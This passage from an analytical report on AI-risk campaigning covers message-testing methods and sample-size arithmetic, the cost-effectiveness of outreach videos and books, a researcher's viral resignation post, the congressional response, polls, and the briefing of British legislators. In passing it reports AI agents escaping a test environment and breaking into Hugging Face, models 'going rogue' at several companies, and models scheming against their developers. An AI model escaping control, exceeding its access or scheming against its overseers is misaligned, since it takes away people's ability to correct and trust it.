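MaxDiff only ranks messages against each other. The table above doesn't show whether the ten people believed any of the messages or went on to sign a petition. A message's score also depends on the alternatives, so extinction could come first if the other three messages were about minor problems such as spelling mistakes and slow websites. Averages also hide strong reactions. If half the respondents pick a message as best and half pick it as worst, it scores zero, the same as a message nobody ever picks. A campaign that needs a few thousand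 committed volunteers might do better with the divisive message.

People can also be wrong about what would move them. *Tell don't ask* (Shreedhar, Hinton and Thomas-Walters, 2026) reports a randomised trial of climate advertisements, run with the protest group Extinction Rebellion on more than 350,000 Facebook users in three British cities. People told the researchers that a gentle and polite message would motivate them. But the urgent advertisements, with pictures of floods and direct instructions, did better, according to LSE's *How climate movements can use social media*. Seismic's respondents may have been better judges of themselves, but a survey of preferences can't show that.

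Seismic also used its wider survey to find the people who would be easiest to mobilise. It sorted respondents in the five countries into 20 groups by their answers to 15 questions. It particularly recommended two groups: keen users of AI who fear for their own jobs, and older, wealthier, socially progressive people who worry about future generations. Both are easier to mobilise because they already vote, protest or sign petitions more than most people. But a message that works on them may not persuade the conservative voters whose representatives' support a bill also needs.

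### Tests of action and belief

In March 2026 Social Change Lab, a British group that studies social movements, published a randomised trial with 3,467 adults in Britain. Participants read about various harms from AI, and the researchers measured their willingness to act. On an index where environmental harm scored 100, job losses scored 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14, the lowest of all. By the end, more than a quarter had signed a real petition for AI regulation. The Lab had said in its funding appeal for the research, *How to mobilize people on AI risk* on Manifund, that there was virtually no research on how to mobilise people around AI governance.

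So extinction came last in two countries and by two different methods, which is fairly strong evidence that it is a weak way to get the general public to act. But an index score of 14 doesn't mean that extinction moved 14% of readers, and a message in last place may still move some people. A ranking also depends heavily on which messages are tested. Environmental harm, which came first in Britain, was not among Seismic's six themes.

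Messages about jobs did much worse in Britain than in Seismic's test. This may be partly because people worry about their jobs without seeing them as a political matter. In Seismic's focus groups, participants cared a great deal about work but tended to think it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. Experiments in several countries with competing political accounts of AI's economic effects are consistent with this. The accounts shifted people's policy preferences in the expected direction but made them less likely to engage in political action, so a campaigner who measured only preferences would have judged the accounts a success.

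The way a message is written matters as well as its theme. The most compelling story tested in *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* was a hypothetical one, set in the future, about an identifiable victim of a nerve agent that an AI had designed. The other stories came from news reports. Trippenbach and colleagues concluded that theme mattered more than framing, but they tried only three messages per theme, so three weak sentences about extinction would have been enough to put that theme last.

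Weaker studies provide some evidence that arguments about extinction change people's beliefs. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares of MIRI gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the results of surveys taken before and after the event. In the main question, respondents gave the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, assuming that outsiders left the companies largely alone. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys.

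Their mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 didn't change it. People who knew little about the subject moved most:

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Mean change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 0 | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 12 | 3 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 1 | +3 |
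| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0 | 2 | −4 |

One more person had never heard of the arguments. Agreement that the risk of extinction should be a global priority started at 93%, which left little room for growth, and rose to 96%.

The audience was very different from the general public. Its members had chosen to spend an evening on a book with "everyone dies" in its title, and on average they put the risk at about 50% before Soares spoke. The study also had no control group. Little besides the event could have changed people's minds in an hour, but answering the same questions twice in a room where the speaker has just argued for one answer could push people towards it. An audience at another AI talk would have made a useful comparison. The speaker and the moderator also wrote the paper. Kestin and Soares discuss the self-selection and the social pressure but don't list the missing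 control group among their limitations.

The size of the change is approximate because people chose among seven bands, and each answer was counted as the middle of its band. Someone who moved from 59% to 61% would count as a rise of 20 points. People also reported their familiarity only after the event, when an hour of discussion may have altered how much they thought they had known. If the pattern is real, it could be because newcomers learned something that the experts already knew, or because they were less able to spot weak points in the argument. The fall among experts is weak evidence because there were only ten of them and two changed their answer.

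*Effective AI Outreach*, a pilot by Wilson from about early 2025, offers weaker evidence still. 100 Americans, including 20 of Wilson's friends and family, each read one of four short texts on catastrophic risk. After an average of three minutes, 79% said the text had made them more concerned and 80% said it had made them more supportive of federal regulation. But Wilson asked them directly whether the text had changed their views, and the possible answers included three degrees of "more" and only one of "less". This encourages people to give agreeable answers, particularly if they know Wilson, and without a control group there is no way to tell how many did.

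Of the four texts, a story in which people gradually lose control of AI did best, and an explanation of how AI systems take their goals too literally did worst. The difference could easily be chance (P = 0.18 for concern). In this analysis, the statistic Cohen's f measures how much the four texts differed from each other, and it would be zero if all four had raised everyone's concern equally. Wilson instead reads it as evidence that the texts had a moderate effect on concern. The pilot is useful mainly as a source of ideas for a larger test.

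### What canvassers and focus groups reported

Canvassers hear people's questions, which surveys mostly miss. In spring 2026, a volunteer with about 160 hours of canvassing experience campaigned in New York for Alex Bores, a candidate for Congress who favoured AI safety measures. The volunteer reported that about 90% of the voters who started talking stayed for the whole conversation about AI, which had never happened with another issue. The volunteer told them that people could lose control of AI and that the companies didn't understand how it worked, but did not ask anyone to agree that extinction was likely or that it mattered more than unemployment.

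A sceptic replied that voters who worry about "losing control" of AI mostly mean that companies, employers and governments will use it on them without asking. Another person found that people usually asked whether AI would take their job and whether it would take over the world, and took the question about jobs more seriously. So voters may agree with a message about "loss of control" partly because the phrase is vague. Canvassers could check by asking voters what they think it means.

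The canvasser's figures cover only people who agreed to talk, during a Democratic primary in one district, and the canvasser alone judged who had been persuaded. A campaign could get much better evidence from the same shifts by randomly assigning one of two scripts to each building and counting how many people leave their contact details for each script.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) suggests a way to combine nearer harms with catastrophe. In July and August 2026 the firm held focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, who turned a dial up or down as they listened to messages. The story that worked with both sexes and both ideologies started with current problems, such as jobs, data centres, harm to children and privacy, then moved to the Hugging Face break-in by OpenAI's agents and ended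 with catastrophe.

A speaker who mainly fears extinction can use this order without hiding anything, and the Hugging Face episode gives listeners a real event to connect with the later danger. This is probably the best message for such a speaker to test first. It still needs testing because dial testing measures how people react while listening, not what they do afterwards, and focus groups are too small to compare two versions reliably.

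### How to test a message

A campaign should first write down the outcome it wants. If it wants emails to legislators, it should count emails. If that is impractical, it can offer a real petition or sign-up form, which is better than asking people whether they are willing to act. It should also measure belief and salience, since a message may change one and not the other.

The next step is to write several rival messages on each theme, so that one clumsy sentence doesn't make a whole theme score badly, as it did with mental health in Seismic's test. The messages should be about the same length and end with the same request. It helps to leave out the speaker's name, unless the campaign wants to test the speaker. The Institute for Family Studies' *The artificial politics of artificial intelligence* removed the names from quotations by well-known people so that voters would react to the words.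 A campaign shouldn't test a message if it would be embarrassed for its audience to learn what the message leaves out, because that message might win.

A computer should then assign each person at random to one message or to a control group that reads something unrelated. Afterwards everyone answers the same neutral questions, such as how likely they think a catastrophe is. The survey shouldn't ask people whether the message changed their mind. The campaign should write down beforehand, ideally in public, which comparison it will judge the messages by, so that it can't pick a more flattering one later.

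The campaign should ask the same people the same questions again about four weeks later, because a message that raises concern only briefly is of little use if the vote is months away. Some people won't reply, and the campaign should check whether more people dropped out after one message than after another.

Finally, the campaign should check whether the message harms particular groups, such as supporters of each party, young people and those who were already worried. A message can work on average while making some people hostile or hopeless. In climate research, reading about the threat of climate change generally made people angrier and more willing to act, but people with authoritarian leanings were less angry and less willing to act, and the threat made their attitudes more authoritarian. But if a campaign looks at 20 groups, about one will show a "significant" result by chance, so it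 should repeat any surprising finding with new people before acting on it.

Most small tests have too few people to detect a realistic effect. Suppose a campaign expects 20% of the control group to sign a petition and wants to know whether its message raises that to 25%. By the usual standards, it wants an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no difference. The number of people needed in each group is roughly

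7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two signing rates and 7.85 comes from the chosen standards. Here that gives 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.1875) / 0.0025, or about 1,090 people per group and 2,180 in total. If 30% of people don't answer the second survey, the campaign has to start with about 1,560 per group, or 3,120 in total. Wilson paid about $1.57 per person for a three-minute survey. At that price the first round would cost roughly $4,900 and the second $3,400.

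The number of people needed depends heavily on the size of the effect. The campaign needs about 290 people per group to detect a rise in signing from 20% to 30%, but about 6,500 to detect a rise from 20% to 22%. With 200 per group, it could detect a rise of about 12 points. With 25 per group, the number who read each of Wilson's texts, signing would have to rise from 20% to about 56% for the campaign to detect the difference.

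Checks on subgroups need still more people. To detect a five-point effect among Republicans alone, the campaign needs about 1,090 Republicans in each group. To detect a five-point difference between the effects on Republicans and Democrats, it needs close to 9,000 people in total, about four times as many as the original test, before allowing for dropouts. Small campaigns can therefore detect only large harms to particular groups before they launch, and should keep checking for smaller ones afterward.

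## Reaching a large public and measuring the result

A message that does well in a test still has to reach people. Campaigners have mostly used open letters, books, online videos, and public statements or resignations by AI company employees. These formats differ in how many people they reach, how much they cost and how much control campaigners keep over the message.

| Format | Known reach | Cost | Control over the message |
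|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter | 31,810 signatures on the 2023 pause letter; nobody has counted the readers | Mostly the organisers' time | Organisers write the text, but every signatory has to accept it |
| Book | Bestseller status, without a sales total | Months or years of writing, which buyers partly repay | Complete inside the book, but most people see only the title and the coverage |
| Online video | From a few thousand views to about 10 million | Often $10,000 to $20,000 per video, sometimes over $100,000 | Complete on the campaign's own channel, partial on a channel it sponsors |
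| Insider's resignation | From about 1 million views to more than 150 million | The insider's job, and sometimes their shares | None for the campaign |

Who signs an open letter often matters more than how many people sign it. In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environment, more than 1,100 employees of frontier developers asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist were among them (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*). By early September the letter had more than 1,300 signatures (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). That is about 4% of the pause letter's total, but these signatories build AI systems, so legislators can't easily dismiss them as uninformed.

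The letter may also have affected the companies. Nolan writes that OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training, partly in response to the employees' concerns, while they investigated their models' break-ins. PBS describes only a pause in some evaluations. The break-ins gave both companies reason to act even without the letter. On 28 August, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

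### What a dollar of video buys

Videos are easier to compare, because YouTube publishes view counts and many creators will share what they spent. Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *Early work on “GiveWell for AI Safety”*, tried to estimate which AI safety channels give donors the most for their money. (GiveWell is an evaluator that compares global health charities by cost-effectiveness.) Their measure is the quality-adjusted viewer-minute:

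views × length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

They divide the result by the cost of making the videos. The three quality factors are matters of judgement:

- Qa is the value of the audience. An average person anywhere in the world counts as 1, and most audiences fall between 1 and 10.
- Qf is how well the video conveys an important message. The average video by Robert Miles, an early AI safety YouTuber, counts as 1.
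- Qm is how closely the message matches what the evaluator wants viewers to hear. It runs from 1 for a perfect match to −1 for the exact opposite.

Costs include a market wage for people who worked unpaid, since they could have been doing something else. Income from advertising and sponsors is subtracted from the total.

*Writing Doom*, a 27-minute film about superintelligence by Suzy Shepherd, makes a simple example. It had 507,000 views. A commenter on the estimate assumed that the average viewer watched a third of it and used the film's $20,000 prize as a stand-in for its cost:

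507,000 × 27 × 1/3 = 4,563,000 viewer-minutes

4,563,000 ÷ $20,000 ≈ 228 viewer-minutes per dollar

This result is not adjusted for quality, and it depends heavily on both assumptions. If the film cost $10,000, the result doubles to 456. If viewers watched only 12% of it, the average for Michaël Trazzi's most viewed podcasts, the result falls to 82.

The quality factors can change the estimate even more. Abramovitch gave Trazzi's YouTube interviews a combined factor of 0.2, while Trazzi, rating his own work, calculated 2.7. Applying those two factors to *Writing Doom* would give 46 and 616 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar.

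Abramovitch and Chen found that good channels produced roughly 150 to 300 quality-adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar. For comparison, they calculated that a donor could get 10 minutes per dollar by paying people the world's average wage to watch videos. Promoting existing videos on YouTube would get about 8, as would a Super Bowl advertisement, though the advertisement's figure rises to 24 after adjusting for its mostly American audience. The comparison figures exclude the cost of making the video.

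Two channels that earn money from their content, AI Species and the podcast Cognitive Revolution, ranked highest. Well-made videos of 5 to 30 minutes generally did better than long podcasts or short clips. Rational Animations had the most views but ranked eighth because it had spent about $4.4 million.

Much of this ranking results from counting minutes watched. Michael Dickens, a commenter, suspected that the first minute someone watches matters far more than the hundredth, and recalculated the results using views per dollar. Dickens also combined the two measures by taking the geometric mean of each channel's views per dollar and viewer-minutes per dollar, both relative to the average channel.

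| Channel | Views per dollar | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| Michaël Trazzi's TikTok clips | 217 | 0.85 |
| AI in Context | 36 | 1.55 |
| AI Species | 35 | 1.52 |
| Future of Life Institute podcast | 35 | 1.06 |
| Cognitive Revolution | 23 | 1.02 |
| The AI Risk Network | 8 | 0.46 |
| Robert Miles | 7 | 0.21 |
| The Inside View (Trazzi's YouTube channel) | 7 | 0.27 |
| Rational Animations | 5 | 0.16 |
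| Doom Debates | 1 | 0.06 |

The TikTok clips rank first by views and fifth on the combined score. AI in Context and AI Species do well on both measures, which makes them the safest choices in the table. But AI in Context, a channel run by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, had released only one full video, which cost about $126,000. A member of its team warned that later videos would probably do less well.

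Abramovitch replied that impact rises a little more slowly than minutes watched, but not slowly enough to matter. Abramovitch would rather have 5 to 6 million people watch an hour-long video than 100 million watch a two-minute one. That implies that a minute of the long video is worth about 60% as much as a minute of the short one. Someone who thinks it is worth 10% as much would get a very different ranking.

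Some of the data were wrong as well. Trazzi pointed out that the 17 million views credited to the Future of Life Institute's podcast belonged to its whole YouTube channel, including popular films about autonomous weapons and nuclear war. The podcast had about 1 million. At the assumed cost of $500,000, that is 2 views per dollar, not 35. The creator's watch-time data raised the unadjusted figure for Trazzi's own TikTok clips from 18 minutes per dollar to 160. Miles calculated that the estimate understated his cost-effectiveness by a factor of at least 12, mainly because it left out his appearances on the channel Computerphile and assumed a cost of $1 million. Chen answered that the $1 million included a wage for years of unpaid work.

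Chen was more confident in the relative rankings than in the value of a single quality-adjusted minute. After these corrections, the opposite seems more reasonable. The broad finding that a good channel gets people to watch for much less than an advertiser pays could still hold if the estimates were wrong by a factor of several, but the order of the channels could not. That finding also applies only to channels that found an audience, and a donor who funds ten new channels has to pay for the ones that fail too.

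### Watching and acting

The more basic objection is that people can watch a video and do nothing. One commenter compared viewer-minutes to the number of mosquito nets a charity hands out, whereas donors care about how many cases of malaria it prevents.

*Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* (Trazzi, 2025) makes this case with a small channel that the original estimate left out. On 30 May 2025, Siliconversations released a video showing viewers how to email their representatives in 17 seconds with a tool made by ControlAI. The video led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least one email for every 40 views. ControlAI also worked with Rational Animations on a video that got 1.4 million views. At the same rate, that video would have produced 35,000 emails, but Trazzi understands from people at both organisations that it produced far fewer than 2,000.

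Trazzi's explanation is that the whole Siliconversations video was about sending the email, while other creators tend to discuss AI risk in general and leave a link in the description. That is plausible, though a small channel's viewers may also be more loyal. Trazzi proposes multiplying views by the quality factors and by the share of viewers who take the requested action. Creators can measure that share with a separate link for each video. But, as Trazzi acknowledges, judging videos only by emails sent would undervalue one that starts a viewer on a slow change of career.

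Abramovitch agrees that donors ultimately want career changes, protests and letters to governments, and defends viewer-minutes as an imperfect proxy for them. He doubts that anyone has acted because of a video shorter than a minute, and thinks people often need one to three years of contact with a subject before they change careers. Three people said they worked in AI safety because of Miles's videos. Abramovitch and Chen published their spreadsheet so that others could enter their own weights, and did not think their results should cause large shifts in funding. Viewer-minutes are a reasonable measure for recruiting researchers, but counting emails is better for a campaign that wants constituents to write to Congress next month.

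Traditional media may be about as cheap. The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that informs the public about AI risk, calculated 254 viewer-minutes per dollar for its articles in outlets such as *TIME*, before adjusting for quality. The group also surveyed people who had seen its work and found that 22% changed their minds about whether AI was an existential risk. It estimates that it has persuaded about 1.8 million people in total. But the audience figures come mostly from circulation, and the founder thinks they may be somewhat high. Many people who buy a magazine never open a particular article, so the 1.8 million is probably much too high.

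### A book as a campaign

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tried to present MIRI's whole argument to general readers. A book gave them far more room than a video would, and they put their conclusion in the title so it would reach the many people who would never read the book.

The book came out in September 2025 and made the bestseller lists, which rank books by sales over a short period but don't publish totals. Soares had asked sympathisers to order early to help it onto the lists, so many of the first buyers probably already agreed with it. Without a sales total or a budget, outsiders can't calculate the cost per reader.

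Reviewers were divided. The *Guardian*'s review was largely favourable, while *New Scientist*'s reviewer found the book readable but its argument fatally flawed. People who read a hostile review still learn what the book claims, but they also get a reason to dismiss it.

A book can do well when measured by the time people spend on it. If 20,000 people each spent five hours reading it, that would total 6 million minutes, more than *Writing Doom* got from its half a million views. The book also gave its authors a reason to appear elsewhere, as Soares did at Harvard.

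### Jacob Coxon's resignation post

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He wrote that staff at OpenAI had not grasped what was at stake, while staff at Anthropic understood it but felt locked in a race.

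Coxon was not a prominent researcher. *The AI twilight zone* (Axios, 2026) reports that he had been at Anthropic for four months and that his post had 142 million views after about 36 hours. *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026) reports that it had passed 150 million by the next afternoon. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024, which made a similar complaint that safety had lost out to products, drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's post on leaving Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, which warned that "the world is in peril", drew about 1 million in 48 hours.

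These figures count views, and one person can account for several. X also counts a view when someone scrolls past without reading. An Associated Press story in Fortune (2026) therefore went too far in reporting that Coxon's post reached more than 100 million people overnight. But the counts for Leike and Sharma have the same problem, and it can't explain a difference of more than a hundredfold between Sharma's post and Coxon's.

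Replies from Coxon's colleagues may account for much of the post's reach. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct, put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years above 10%, and said that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, two other safety researchers at Anthropic, also backed Coxon's account. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, found these replies more shocking than the resignation. A departing employee can look disgruntled, but senior staff rarely agree in public that their employer's product might kill everyone. The post was already spreading when they replied, though, and without hourly view counts it is impossible to tell how much the replies added to its reach.

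The summer's incidents had also given the warning something concrete to refer to. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all reported models that went rogue, and Forlini thinks the break-in at Hugging Face made the danger tangible. This helps explain why Sharma's post, which came five months before the incidents, did so much worse. But the employees' letter drew far less attention too, even though it came right after the Hugging Face break-in and had far more eminent signatories. So the incidents were probably not enough by themselves to cause such a sensation.

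Lichtenberg puts more weight on anger over data centres. Three separate trackers showed American opinion turning against them in February and March 2026, and by September at least 71% of people in two polls opposed having one nearby. People who resent AI companies over their electricity bills may be more willing to believe other bad things about them. That would explain why the public paid more attention in 2026 than in 2023 or 2024, when few people had heard of the issue. It explains less of the gap between February and September, since opinion was already turning when Sharma resigned. There is also no evidence that the people who shared Coxon's post were angry about data centres.

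The explanation least flattering to campaigners is an availability cascade, Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a process in which repetition makes a belief seem more plausible, which leads more people to repeat it. This can happen whether or not the belief is true. A cascade may start almost by accident, depending, for example, on which large account shares a post first. Coxon gave interviews on the day of the post, and the singer Sheryl Crow urged her Instagram followers to take him seriously, so people soon came across the warning in several places.

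A cascade would explain the enormous gap between similar posts better than any difference in their content. But that explanation is hard to disprove, because almost any runaway success looks like a cascade afterwards. Most likely, the incidents and the dislike of AI companies made a large reaction possible, the colleagues' replies made this post more credible than earlier ones, and luck accounted for much of the rest. Campaigners can prepare for a similar moment but can't create one by copying the post.

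The post had an obvious weakness as campaigning. Forlini complains that Coxon offered no documents, named no project that should stop and proposed no law. Coxon mainly asked other researchers to consider calling for different conditions. The journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of spreading fear without evidence of specific negligence, and expected "terrible policy" to follow. Others on social media told people to call their legislators, but there is no public count of how many did. Nobody can show what the public did after the post's 150 million views, whereas Siliconversations can show 2,000 emails from 80,000 views.

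Forlini nevertheless thinks the post was valuable because it made speaking easier for other insiders. The charge that warnings about AI are marketing was also somewhat harder to make against Coxon, who told Axios in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his shares vested. With Anthropic heading for a valuation of up to $2 trillion, leaving then could have cost him a lot of money, and a campaign can't ask many people to do the same.

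### What legislators did next

Politicians reacted within two days. Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, accused the companies of a "blind race to build a death machine first". Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, who usually advocates beating China in AI, called the risk "scary as hell". Representative Anna Paulina Luna, another Republican, asked for a special session of the House on AI. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal each wrote to OpenAI asking for information. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence. Rozen, reporting for Reuters, found that the reaction was broader than the response to earlier warnings by insiders, because it included legislators who rarely push hard on AI rules.

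A bill from Cruz, the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Senate majority leader, John Thune, looked like the most promising result. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that the senators might introduce it the following week. LaCasse (2026), summarising that report for a privacy professionals' association, wrote that Coxon's resignation had largely motivated the bill.

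Coxon's resignation can't have originally prompted Thune and Klobuchar's bill, because the senators were already due to bring it forward in September. By Thune's account to Reuters in late July, his work on the bill had already been going on for some time, and on 30 July Klobuchar promised to advance a bill with him immediately after the August recess (Whitford, 2026). Other proposals also came before the resignation. On 23 July, days after OpenAI disclosed its models' escape, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill to let the government order emergency shutdowns (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). Bernie Sanders announced a ban on superintelligence on 3 September (Axios, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026).

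The post may still have added urgency, but it was not enough to get a bill through. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that by mid-September the senators were discussing a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. On 16 September, eight days after the post, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the chance of action before the midterm elections as essentially gone. Senator John Kennedy had a narrower bill that would require companies to keep their own kill switch, and he thought anything broader would be impossible before the elections.

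Two weeks later the bipartisan talks were at a standstill. Cruz said that the senators had not agreed on the bill and that a committee could not take it up until after the elections (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). The bill that people in Washington thought most likely to pass had stalled within three weeks of the most widely seen warning about AI in history. Reaching more people would probably not have fixed that, because the senators were stuck on what the bill should contain.

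### Polls before and after

Polls from the following weeks found that many Americans were worried about AI. In the Quinnipiac University survey released on 30 September, 38% of American adults were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". In the same survey, 47% wanted companies to slow the development of powerful AI, and 30% wanted them to stop until someone could evaluate its safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a poll published on 18 September, also found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

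That 73% is not directly comparable with the 27% of registered voters who thought AI was likely to cause human extinction in The Argument's poll of 29 May to 3 June, so the two figures don't show that fear nearly tripled. The polls asked different questions. Someone who gives extinction a 5% chance could truthfully be "somewhat concerned" that AI could potentially threaten human survival while denying that extinction is likely. The poll that found 73% also surveyed adults, not just registered voters.

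Quinnipiac did repeat one question from its survey of 30 March. In September, 53% thought AI would do "more harm than good" in their day-to-day lives and 34% thought the opposite, which Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes as little changed. So neither the rogue agents nor Coxon's post seems to have much changed how people expected AI to affect their daily lives. People may still have become more afraid of extinction, since a person can find a chatbot useful and worry about its successors. Coxon had warned mainly about AI that nobody could control, but the September survey found that 52% worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, against 33% who worried more about AI agents acting autonomously.

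Even a large rise on an identical question would not show that Coxon caused it. Between spring and autumn, people heard about rogue agents in at least three companies and about researchers who had used AI to develop new viruses. OpenAI released its Astra model on 3 September, and its president suggested that the model might count as artificial general intelligence. On the day of Coxon's post, OpenAI told reporters about a mathematical breakthrough by one of its models. A poll taken in March and again in late September reflects the combined effect of all these events.

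Pollsters could have estimated the post's effect better if they had been surveying people in the days around 8 September. They could have compared people who happened to answer just before the post with those who answered just after it. That would rule out the summer's incidents as the cause of any difference, but not other news from the same week. A randomised test would measure how reading the post affects people, but not the effect of a whole country talking about it.

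### The awareness survey

The Existential Risk Observatory has the best record over several years, having asked Americans the same open question since December 2022. It asks them to name three events that might wipe out humanity in the coming century, starting with the most likely. Anyone who names AI, "robots" or "computers" counts as aware of the risk, but "technology" does not count. Unlike a question about whether people are worried about AI, this one doesn't mention AI and so avoids suggesting the answer.

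| Survey | Share who named AI |
|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% |
| April 2023 | 12% |
| April 2024 | 15% |
| December 2025 | 24% |
| August 2026 | 34% |

The latest result was online by 19 August, almost three weeks before Coxon's post. A campaigner who had asked the question only in December 2025 and October 2026 might easily have credited the post with a rise that had already happened. The Observatory suggests that faster AI progress and the summer of rogue AI caused the rise, but describes this as an impression.

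The rise is probably real. Each survey had 300 people, so each result has a margin of error of about five points, and the increase between the last two surveys was probably between 3 and 17 points. The pace is less certain. Awareness rose by about 1.2 points a month between December 2025 and August 2026, up from less than half a point a month over the previous 20 months. It also rose by about 1.2 points a month just after ChatGPT's release, but that figure is based on a five-point change between two small samples.

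The 34% figure is much less informative about Americans in general. Participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys, and they probably spend more time online and hear more about AI than most people. Some gave careless or contradictory answers. The Observatory does not consider the 34% very meaningful on its own and puts more trust in the direction of change. But that direction could also be misleading if the mix of people on Prolific has changed since 2022.

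Respondents can also name AI as a possible cause of extinction without expecting it to kill everyone. They have to list three causes even if they think extinction extremely unlikely, and may put AI third, after nuclear war and an asteroid, because it has been in the news. Campaigners could learn more from the survey by reporting how many people put AI first, and by asking respondents afterwards how likely they think extinction is and how much the issue matters to their vote.

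## Briefing legislators

Campaigners who meet legislators in person can explain the problem at length, answer objections and hand over a draft law, which they can't do through a viral post. ControlAI's campaign in the United Kingdom is the best-documented attempt to brief legislators on AI risk, although most of the documentation comes from ControlAI itself or people close to it.

### Getting a meeting

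Leticia García Martínez, who leads ControlAI's work with British parliamentarians, began in autumn 2024 with no contacts in Parliament. By February 2026 García Martínez had given 140 introductory briefings, 126 to parliamentarians and 14 to their staff alone. Members of the House of Commons (MPs) made up 42% of the total, members of the unelected House of Lords (peers) 35%, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures 22%.

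García Martínez writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that the first approach was to look for parliamentarians who had already shown an interest in AI, but this was slow and there were few of them. Cold emails worked better than expected. García Martínez says success often depends on being at the top of someone's inbox at the right moment, so an unanswered email or two doesn't mean the recipient isn't interested. García Martínez kept writing, politely, and reports that nobody got angry and some people were grateful, though anyone who was annoyed may not have replied. At the end of each meeting, García Martínez tried to ask which colleague might also be interested, and asked for an introduction if that person was hard to reach.

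One person can hold many meetings with congressional staff in a short time. In *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, Orpheus recalls having 50 to 70 in May and June 2023.

### The first 45 minutes

About 80% to 85% of the parliamentarians in the first 70 or so briefings had only a passing familiarity with AI, mostly from using a chatbot for simple tasks. One staff member thought ChatGPT was useful only for chicken recipes, and that the recipes weren't very good. Listeners like this need an explanation that starts with more basic ideas than most experts would choose and avoids terms such as "frontier systems" or "jailbreaking".

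García Martínez advises against opening with the claim that AI could cause extinction, because the listener will ask how, and an adviser from a campaign group has little authority to answer. García Martínez instead shows the listener the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement and its signatories, explains who Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are, and points out the heads of the main AI companies. The conversation then turns to what worries these people. If the listener suspects the company heads of hyping their products, García Martínez replies that Hinton left Google to speak freely and that some employees gave up millions of dollars in shares to do the same.

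Citing the statement works because its signatories have authority, but many AI experts did not sign it, and some think it is wrong. A legislator who learns this later from a company lobbyist may feel misled, so the briefer should mention the disagreement first.

García Martínez then compares AI with other dangerous industries. Engineers have to show that a bridge will hold before anyone drives over it, and drug companies have to test a medicine before they sell it. Listeners usually accept the comparison, but some start talking about bridges, which uses up the meeting time. García Martínez also brings polls, recent newspaper articles and research in which AI models schemed against their developers. Parliamentarians often ask to keep the articles.

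The explanation has to be simple enough for the legislator to repeat, because constituents may ask an MP why they support the campaign, and the MP needs to be able to give the argument themselves. ControlAI often says that AI is "grown, not built", meaning that developers train a system on data rather than write its behaviour line by line.

A listener's objections often rest on an unstated assumption. One parliamentarian was unworried because they thought a company's board would stop it from building anything too dangerous. García Martínez suggests asking someone who says this whether boards always work that well.

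To García Martínez's surprise, politicians' personal backgrounds, such as a degree in computer science or a child working in technology, mattered more in briefings than whether they were Labour or Conservative. García Martínez warns against changing the message to please one party, because politicians talk to each other and will notice. Briefers should also say how sure they are of each claim and admit when a question is outside their expertise. This makes them easier to trust in a legislature, where many people try to sound confident.

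### Asking for something specific

Halfway through one briefing, a parliamentarian interrupted to ask what they could do, because they could "go home very aware" and still not know. García Martínez has since raised next steps earlier in the conversation. A legislator can put a written question to a minister, speak in a debate, sponsor an amendment or introduce a colleague.

ControlAI first asked legislators to publicly sign a statement. The statement reports that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads consider the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It contrasts useful specialised AI with superintelligence, which "would compromise national and global security", and calls on the UK to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems.

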